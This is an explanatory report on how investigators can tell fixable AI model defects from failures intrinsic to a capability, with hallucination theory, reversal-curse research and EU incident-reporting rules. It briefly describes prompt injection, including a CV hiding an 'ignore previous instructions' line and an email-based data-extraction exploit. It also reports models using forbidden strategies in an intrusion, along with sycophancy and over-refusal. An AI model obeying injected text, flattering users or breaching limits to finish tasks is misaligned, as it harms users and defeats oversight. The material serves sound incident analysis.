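# How to tell fixable model defects from failures intrinsic to a capability

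## Model failures and why the kind of failure matters

An AI model's failure may be a fixable defect, which developers can remove through training or engineering. Or it may be intrinsic to a capability, which means developers can't remove it without weakening an ability that makes the model useful. Investigators of AI incidents have to tell the two apart, often early and with little evidence, because the remedy depends on the kind of failure.

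The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that makers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When a model contributes to serious harm, a company that has signed the chapter must report, among other things, the chain of events, what it has done or intends to do in response, and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed. The response goes in an initial report, due two to fifteen days after the company learns of its model's involvement. The root cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so the company may have to write down a remedy before anyone knows the cause. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to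 assess and mitigate the related risks, even though the failure itself may remain.

There is little guidance on what to write under "cause". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's reporting template requires relatively little on this at first: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?"

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on unnoticed measurement failures in AI systems, describes two harmful kinds of wrong answer that could look much the same to a user. In one, a model returns outdated regulatory information because its document index is stale. Someone can refresh the index without changing the model. In the other, a model makes up legal citations, as happened in the New York lawsuit Mata v. Avianca. That case has no index to refresh, and the paper classes it as a missing safeguard because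 the use was high-stakes and no step verified the model's output.

The investigator's options are to retrain the model, redesign the system around it, or restrict its use. Retraining makes sense when the failure comes from what the model learned, for instance when the developer trained it on ratings from users who favored agreeable answers over correct ones. If training can't make the failure rare enough, ordinary software can look up every citation before a lawyer sees it, or the developer can remove the model's access to email. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company has to keep the model out of that job.

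A company that misdiagnoses a model failure can spend months on retraining that will not remove it, or accept as intrinsic a defect that a developer could remove in a minute. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A developer can remove a bad instruction from the system prompt without retraining the model.

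Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. When a cause fits more than one heading, they advise analysts to choose the one that best helps identify a remedy. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of behaviour whose instances the same concrete mitigation could detect or prevent, and "be more careful" does not count as concrete. This definition is useful because it immediately separates the stale index from the invented citation. It does not establish whether a given mitigation works well enough, or how much it reduces capability.

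The entry under "cause" can also change later. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI recounts that it first understood a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, primarily as a security issue. It later attributed the intrusion to its own models resorting to misaligned (unwanted) strategies to solve hard tasks. Tighter security might be enough to address a break-in, but models that use forbidden methods on hard tasks also call for changes in training.

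### How developers make a language model

What a developer can change in a language model depends on how the model was made. A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to write a whole answer. The function's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which there are often hundreds of billions. These start out random, and training adjusts them rather than a person setting them by hand.

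In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and at each point compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. In pretraining it is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 1.39 if it was one quarter. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The penalty measures how well the model predicts text, and truth affects it only indirectly, through what people happened to write.

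A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so when given an exam question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer. Post-training uses different objectives to train the model towards the behaviour its developers want. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. The result depends on the quality of the feedback. Ezell and colleagues give the example of developers who reward a model for refusing malicious requests and end up with one that refuses too much.

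Scale refers to the number of parameters in a model, the amount of text it is trained on, and the computing power used to train it. Performance has improved with scale so regularly that researchers call the relationships between them scaling laws. Average performance can improve while a particular failure persists or gets worse, so researchers have to measure each failure separately.

The product customers use contains more than the model. Developers add a system prompt, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the tools and the user.

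### What a repair looks like in ordinary software

SQL injection shows how completely programmers can sometimes get rid of a fault. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Say a shop's website lets customers look up their records by name. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks, so that a visitor called Alice produces:

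`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Alice'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a name. The opening quotation mark closes the name early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database hands over every customer's record.

The proper remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command with the placeholder in it, so the visitor's text can only be a value to compare with names. A customer named O'Brien can find his record, and the database looks up an attack such as `' OR '1'='1` as an ordinary name. Rejecting any input that contains a quotation mark is a worse fix, because it locks out O'Brien and attackers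 will look for inputs that the filter misses.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recounts the history of SQL injection. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites ran on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of break-ins, defaults improved, and the attack is now rare on websites. It took that long because programmers had not adopted the fix. The fix also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and customer search works as well as it did before.

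### Why a trained model has no line to correct

The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it may contain no errors even when the model invents a court case. A behaviour like this is encoded in the model's parameters, generally a great many of them, and those parameters also affect many other behaviours, including ones the developer wants to keep.

Researchers have edited parameters directly to change particular facts that a model has learned, but Ezell and colleagues cite work in which some such edits lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. Developers usually train the model further instead, which changes many parameters at once. This lowers the failure rate, say from five wrong answers in a hundred to one, on the prompts that somebody thought to test. A programmer can read a parameterised query and see why it blocks SQL injection, but no one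 can yet tell from a model's parameters that a failure is gone.

Tracing a failure back to its cause is hard for the same reason. Ezell and colleagues note that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

The industry records these two kinds of failure differently. Security teams give each software vulnerability a number in a public catalogue, the CVE list, so that everyone can track the same flaw. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws in the software it distributes, but its policy excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and directs people to report them through other channels.

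AI products have plenty of ordinary software bugs. A coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs software through tools, may fail to correct an error because its scaffolding doesn't pass on all the terminal messages. From outside, the model appears unable to program, but a programmer can fix the scaffolding as they would any other software. An investigator should rule out bugs like this before considering deeper explanations.

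### Two failures that keep coming back

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood that a language model produces. In Mata v. Avianca, lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up, including their names and quotations. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucination, which is unintentional, from disinformation that people deliberately use a model to produce. They also sorted Reddit discussions of seven chatbots by the kind of risk users described. Problems of validity and reliability came up most often, though that category includes more than hallucination, and people who post about chatbots on Reddit are not a random sample of users.

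In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model may do so. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) used instructions in an email to extract sensitive user data. As in SQL injection, text meant as data ends up acting as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix.

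### Four markers

An investigator facing either failure can look for four markers, observable properties that are evidence of which kind of failure it is, but not proof. The first is whether the failure follows from the training objective. If scoring well on the objective pushes a model towards the failure, more of the same training is unlikely to remove it. The second is whether the failure grows with capability, since a fault left over from too little training should shrink as models improve. The third is whether the failure recurs in models that different developers trained independently, which would count against one company's mistake as the explanation. The fourth is whether the failure survives targeted mitigation, a change aimed at this one failure and tested on whether the failure declines.

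The four markers come from different lines of research, and nobody designed them as a set. The argument from the objective comes from learning theory, and the evidence on whether failures grow with capability comes from research on scaling. The third marker comes from work that compares the errors of different models. The fourth draws heavily on computer security, where researchers attack a defence before they trust it. Researchers in these areas use different terms and seldom cite one another, and no standards body has combined the markers into a common procedure.

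Even the simpler job of classifying AI incidents has no agreed method. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardised system and call the analysis of incidents "nascent". The taxonomies they survey sort incidents by cause or by harm, not by whether anyone could have removed the failure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several of these taxonomies but has not applied any of them to all its records. Developers have no settled practice either. In September 2026, after confirming its role in an incident in which AI agents had filled a German wiki, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems misbehave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and the wiki incident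 did not clearly fall under either category.

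## What "fixable" and "intrinsic to a capability" mean

Whether a failure is fixable depends on how rare it can become, by what means, and at what cost to the model's usefulness. All three go into one quantity, the lowest achievable failure rate, written F(S, c). S is the scope of change, meaning everything the person judging is prepared to alter. It might include only the prompt, or also filters, fine-tuning (a short round of further training on chosen examples), full retraining, the training objective, the architecture, or the software around the model. The number c is the level of capability the system has to keep. F(S, c) is the smallest failure rate that any change in S can reach while capability stays at c or above:

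F(S, c) = min { failure rate after change s : s is in S, and capability after s is at least c }

Classifying a failure also requires choosing a tolerable failure rate. With c set to the model's present capability, the failure is a fixable defect within S if F(S, c) is at or below that rate, and capability-intrinsic within S if F(S, c) is above it. In the second case, reaching the tolerable rate within S means giving up some capability, or all of it by switching the model off. Widening S never raises F, because every earlier option remains open, and raising c never lowers F, because it can only rule options out.

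This definition isn't standard, but learning theory has similar ideas. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses opt(G), the lowest error rate of any classifier in a family G. Its simplest example is the trigram model, which picks each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of" in both cases. If it continues with "her mind" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first case and at least p in the second, so its average error rate is at least one half. More training data can't lower that bound, but a model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

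*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes another related distinction. It holds fixed the share of inputs that a classifier answers, much as F holds capability fixed, and splits the classifier's shortfall into parts. The part due to label noise is irreducible, but a developer can work on reducing the parts due to a poorly fitted model or a poor choice of which inputs to answer.

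### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a law firm uses a model for research. On a set of test questions, it answers 70% correctly, cites a non-existent case in 12%, and says it doesn't know in the rest. The firm can tolerate invented citations on at most 2% of questions. The figures are made up, and so is the assumption that the table lists every possible change.

| Change | What it alters | Correct answers | Invented citations |
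|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 70% | 12% |
| Ask for a quotation from each case | Prompt | 70% | 10% |
| Ask for citations only when certain | Prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Tell the model to answer nothing | Prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Train on examples of admitting ignorance | Fine-tuning | 70% | 6% |
| Look up every citation in a database | Surrounding system | 70% | 0.5% |

If the firm can change only the prompt, F at 70% capability is 10%. If it can also fine-tune the model, F falls to 6%, which is still three times the tolerable rate, so the failure is intrinsic within that scope. If it can also add the database lookup, F falls to 0.5%, and the same model's failure is a fixable defect.

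In practice, an investigator never has the whole table. Each tested change gives an upper bound on F, since the true minimum may be lower. An investigator can therefore show that a failure is fixable by finding one change that works, but can't conclude that it is intrinsic because fifty changes didn't.

Plaut (2026) encountered this gap between the results of training and the true minimum in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He trained four open models on simulated tasks with tools, scoring safety and helpfulness separately. The results fell along a single sloping line, with safer models less helpful, and training for both at once only produced another point on it. That line was not F, because better behaviour was possible than the training had found. The training data included models that scored high on both, and one fairly simple way to do so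 was to gather information and then offer the user clear options instead of acting.

### The model that never answers

The row with two zeros shows why the definition holds capability fixed. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, treats this as the trivial case of abstention (declining to answer) and considers the substantive question to be how much a system can answer while staying correct. Without c in the definition, every hallucination would count as fixable, because a model could avoid it by never answering.

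Training can produce this model by accident. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models full reward for success, partial reward for a safe fallback, and none for an error. In one experiment, a language model played Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Playing safe without finishing counted as the fallback and earned half the reward. Under a standard reinforcement learning method, the model ended with an error rate of 0%, which would have looked perfect on its own, but its success rate was also 0%.

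Holding capability fixed also clears up part of the argument over whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, says it isn't, because models can abstain when uncertain. The paper itself describes a system built from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or compute. This system would never hallucinate, but it also couldn't summarise a contract. The example shows that F is zero when c is very low, and leaves open what F is at the level of capability people pay for.

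How capability is measured also matters, and the share of questions a model answers correctly is a better measure than the share it attempts. If capability meant attempting questions, every "I don't know" would count as a loss, even one that replaced a wrong guess, and hallucination would be intrinsic almost by definition. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. So, at least on this test, a model didn't need Gemma's higher hallucination rate to give as many correct answers. Models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which reduces capability wherever they would have been right.

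### One failure, several verdicts

The reversal curse shows how much the verdict of "fixable" or "intrinsic" can depend on which changes are considered. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as a sentence naming the composer of a fictitious piece of music. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

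Rewording the question didn't help. The model could easily reverse a fact included in the prompt, but a user who can supply the fact has little need to ask about it. The failure is therefore intrinsic for someone who can change only the wording of the question.

Retraining gives a different result. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes splitting training text into chunks and training on the chunks in both normal and reverse order. On fictitious facts, accuracy in the untaught direction rose from 0% to between 70% and 100%. Using the method in pretraining did not harm the model's ordinary forward prediction.

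Masked diffusion models largely avoid the problem. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained very small versions of both on pairs of letters in one order only. When tested in reverse, the autoregressive model scored 0% and the masked diffusion model scored between 34% and 56%, depending on the length of the sequence. With another way of encoding position, the masked diffusion model scored above 99% at the two lengths they report. These results from toy models don't establish that a masked diffusion model could match a commercial chatbot's other abilities, which the c in F(S, c) would require.

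Whether a failure counts as fixable also depends on how the investigator describes it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) got models to answer reversed questions, in one dataset up to 100% of the time, by training them to fill in masked words. This worked only if the model sometimes had to predict, during training, the name it would later have to supply. The models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The training therefore fixes the failure if it is described as "cannot answer the reversed question", but probably not if it is described as "does not draw obvious conclusions from what it has learned".

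Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to fix a failure. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for brief answers reversed the ranking. Other failures have to be fixed in the code around the model. *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (2024) uses "defect" for faults in the code of agent software and reports 889 of them in real projects. A customer who can edit only the prompt can't repair them.

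The scope should also include the information available to the model. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. Extra context closes part of the gap between that ceiling and perfect reliability, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. A developer who isn't allowed to add a search tool therefore faces a lower ceiling than one who is, however large the model.

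### Four properties that are easy to mistake for "intrinsic"

How often a failure occurs doesn't determine whether it is fixable. The Minesweeper model took the fallback in every game, and Arora and colleagues traced this to the training method. The closer a model gets to always falling back, the smaller the adjustments the standard method makes, until they have almost no effect. When they switched to a method that keeps the adjustments from shrinking away, and left the half reward for falling back unchanged, the model completed 77.4% of its games. A rare failure can be intrinsic, such as one error in ten thousand when the tolerable rate is one in a million and nothing in scope can achieve that rate.

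The reversal curse persisted when Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, other model families, paraphrases of each fact, and extra examples in both orders. "Nothing helps," they wrote. According to *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), much later research took the failure to be a fundamental limit of autoregressive models. Ma, Huang and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a small model's accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. That improvement is evidence against a fundamental limit, though half the answers were still wrong.

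*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on a knowledge test stayed flat as model size increased in two older model families. The paper leaves open whether other training methods or architectures would change that.

**Shared by current models.** In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and models from Meta and Anthropic did about as badly. These models receive words as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The three companies' models shared the failure because the companies had made a similar choice about how to represent text, and the failure could be avoided.

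Some taxonomies of hallucination use "intrinsic" differently. They call an answer intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Under those taxonomies, miscounting the letters in a word the user has typed is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is a fixable defect as this report uses the term.

A failure can be called intrinsic because it is **impossible to bring to exactly zero**. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination an intrinsic property of language models, partly because theorems about computation imply that every model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. But those inputs can still be a tiny share of what people type. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many possible prompts, and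 most users would never see it happen.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. The paper compares this with information theory, where engineers routinely accept errors whose probability they can make as small as they want. The proof does not establish that anyone could collect that much data. The definition of F includes a tolerable rate because the result shows that "never exactly zero" is the wrong test.

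### If anything may change, is anything intrinsic?

One could object that whether a failure counts as fixable depends entirely on S. If S is wide enough, almost any failure is fixable, because one could swap the architecture, wait for better data, or have a lawyer read every answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that perfectly matched an error-free source of training text would make no errors, but that building it would take a prohibitive amount of data. If there is no limit on data, S includes that model.

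The objection is mostly right, and it is a good reason to state the scope whenever we call a failure "intrinsic". A few failures would remain even if S were unlimited. If a request is ambiguous and nothing the user has written or done settles what they meant, no machine can reliably guess it. But few incidents are of that kind, and investigators are limited by a budget, a deadline, and a system that customers are using. A fix that needs a new architecture three years away is outside the scope of a report due in 60 days.

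Cost therefore belongs in S along with the list of permitted changes. Calling a failure "intrinsic" without qualification invites an argument about what some future machine might do. If the verdict is "intrinsic unless we replace the model, which we can't do this year", the company knows to restrict the model's use in the meantime, and a reader knows what would change the verdict. It is also a mistake to make S so small that fixable failures look intrinsic. A company that considers only rewording its prompt will find many failures it can't fix that way, including some caused by bugs in its own code.

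### What the markers are evidence of

Nobody can measure F directly, because it is a minimum over possible changes, most of which nobody has tried. The four markers are ways of estimating it. If a failure helps a model score well on its training objective, F is probably high for any scope that keeps that objective. If the failure grows as models improve, F may rise with c. If the failure recurs in independently trained models, that suggests several teams working within similar scopes all ended up above the tolerable rate. If the failure survives targeted mitigation, those attempts have not lowered the upper bound on F far enough.

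Any of these can mislead, so none of them belongs in the definition. If the definition of "intrinsic" included surviving mitigation, the reversal curse would have been intrinsic in 2023 and stopped being so in 2024, when researchers thought of training on reversed text.

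## Does the failure follow from the training objective?

The first marker applies when a training objective gives a failure a better score than the behaviour people want. Training pushes the model towards better scores, so it produces the failure, and more training on the same objective won't remove it.

Almost any failure can be blamed on the training objective, so a loose argument for doing so is weak evidence. For example, pretraining rewards likely text rather than true text. That could be used to explain every falsehood, but it doesn't explain why models hardly ever misspell a word or name the wrong capital for France. A reliable argument has to predict where the failure will be rare as well as where it will be common.

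The most developed derivation of this kind concerns hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace hallucination to two pressures, one from pretraining and one from how the field grades models. The article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises their September 2025 preprint.

### Writing valid answers is harder than recognising them

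Kalai and colleagues start from an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors. Sort every plausible response into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, and let err be the probability that the trained model writes an error. Now use the model as a classifier that answers the question "is this valid?" Half of its test items are valid responses, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a response if the model would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If it misclassifies a fraction err_iiv of the items, then

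err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the responses the classifier accepts and their total probability under the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier instead rejects valid responses that make up 10% of the training distribution, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model must put about 10% of its probability on responses below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid responses, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% therefore goes to errors, which is about twice the 5% that the rejected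 responses add to err_iiv.

As an example of the theorem, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the year. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. Two responses are valid, the right date and "I don't know", so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

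A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, even where people writing about this person would have given the date. But it gives all its probability to a response that the training distribution doesn't contain, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model that has no way of knowing a fact can avoid the error only by departing from the distribution it was pretrained to match.

### Why pretraining keeps a model calibrated

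This matters only if pretrained models have a small δ, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they should. They multiply the model's probabilities for the responses the classifier accepts by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the average pretraining penalty is the model's total probability for those responses minus their true share, and the absolute value of that slope is δ.

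If the model gives the accepted responses a total probability of 60% and their true share is 70%, the slope is −0.1, and raising s by 1% lowers the average penalty by about 0.001. Training moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty, so it should keep closing the gap between the model's probability and the true share until the slope is near zero. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, which seems safe for a large model.

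Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but useless. Still, the prediction fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. This test is narrower than the theorem requires, since the theorem concerns everything a model might write.

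The pretraining objective rewards the failure only indirectly. It directly rewards spreading probability over the possibilities when the data doesn't settle which is right, and a model that writes text by sampling from that distribution will write falsehoods.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already addressed how often the data fails to settle the matter, in a simpler case with no prompts and no option of abstaining. It separates systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning a rule, from arbitrary ones, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. No rule predicts the arbitrary facts, and most made-up statements of that kind would be false. The paper proves that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least close to the share of facts that appear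 exactly once in training.

The newer theorem adds prompts and abstention. Its central quantity is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. This rate estimates the chance that a new example concerns a fact absent from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we set aside one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data equals the singleton rate, and a new example is much like the one set aside.

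For such a fact, nothing in training depended on the right answer. One can therefore imagine somebody choosing the answer at random after training has finished, and then the classifier is wrong on half its test items for that fact, on average, whatever the model learned. Doubling a half gives one, so unseen facts add their whole share, about sr, to the error rate. With the corrections, and with probability of at least 99%,

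err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Then sr is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the next term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the numerator of the third term is 145.5. The square root of N is 10,000, so that term is 1.46 points. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate on questions drawn from the same distribution is at least 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18%.

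The bound contains a square root because a random sample's deviation from its average shrinks with √N rather than with N, as the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the third term is 11.8 points and the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%. With ten thousand, the bound is below zero. The same proof constructs a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. In the 100-million case, this model's error rate is at most 20.1%, so nobody could raise the 18% floor by much.

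The theorem is also the best support for the claim that more of the same training won't help. It covers any algorithm that learns from those N examples, whatever its size or architecture. Cleaning the text doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes clean text, and it allows the text to contain many examples of "I don't know". More data helps if it repeats the rare facts, but new text also introduces new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in the power-law distributions common in language, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

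The theorem separates country capitals from facts on which some errors are expected, which a loose argument from the training objective can't do. Almost every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero. The theorem therefore sets no lower bound on the error rate for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong.

### Where the theorem has nothing to say

Invented citations are harder to explain by singleton rate. Authors, universities and indexes all repeat the titles of publications, so titles should have a low singleton rate, yet invented ones are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that a model simply stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. This differs from the singleton explanation and is closer to the one they give for letter counting. Court decisions are probably repeated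 too, since later decisions cite the ones that matter. If so, the singleton theorem doesn't account for the fictitious cases in Mata v. Avianca.

The theorem also uses "fact" in a technical sense. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in the 2023 paper's framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true.

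### Experiments on the singleton relation

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relation by controlling how often facts repeat. The study trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This gap between the two is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the share of single facts, because the models' miscalibration rose along with that share.

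Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) on invented biographies, and again found that the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. The coefficients varied so much between models that they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ran a test on newer models in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. When that share was higher, the model proposed more formulas it hadn't seen, including more that matched real materials and more that were false.

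Chemical facts are less arbitrary than birthdays, so a guess about an unseen material has some chance of being right. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, such a guess would almost never be right. The experiment therefore supports the link between rare facts and hallucination, but it also shows that their setting is a special case.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models asked to assign it a standard code invented one. The result is a reason to doubt the simple rule that rarer concepts are hallucinated more, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the summaries may look nothing like the models' training data.

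### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle undo all this by teaching models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't fully done so because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than an abstention. A model with probability q of being right earns q on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever q is above zero.

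Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "September 10" when it doesn't know someone's birthday. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Over a thousand such questions, the model would earn about three points and give about 997 false dates, while a model that admitted it didn't know would score zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that are prominent on leaderboards or in developers' announcements. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get a 5 or 6.

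The best strategy depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, once with just the question and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

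| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini a score of −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini a score of −56.2.

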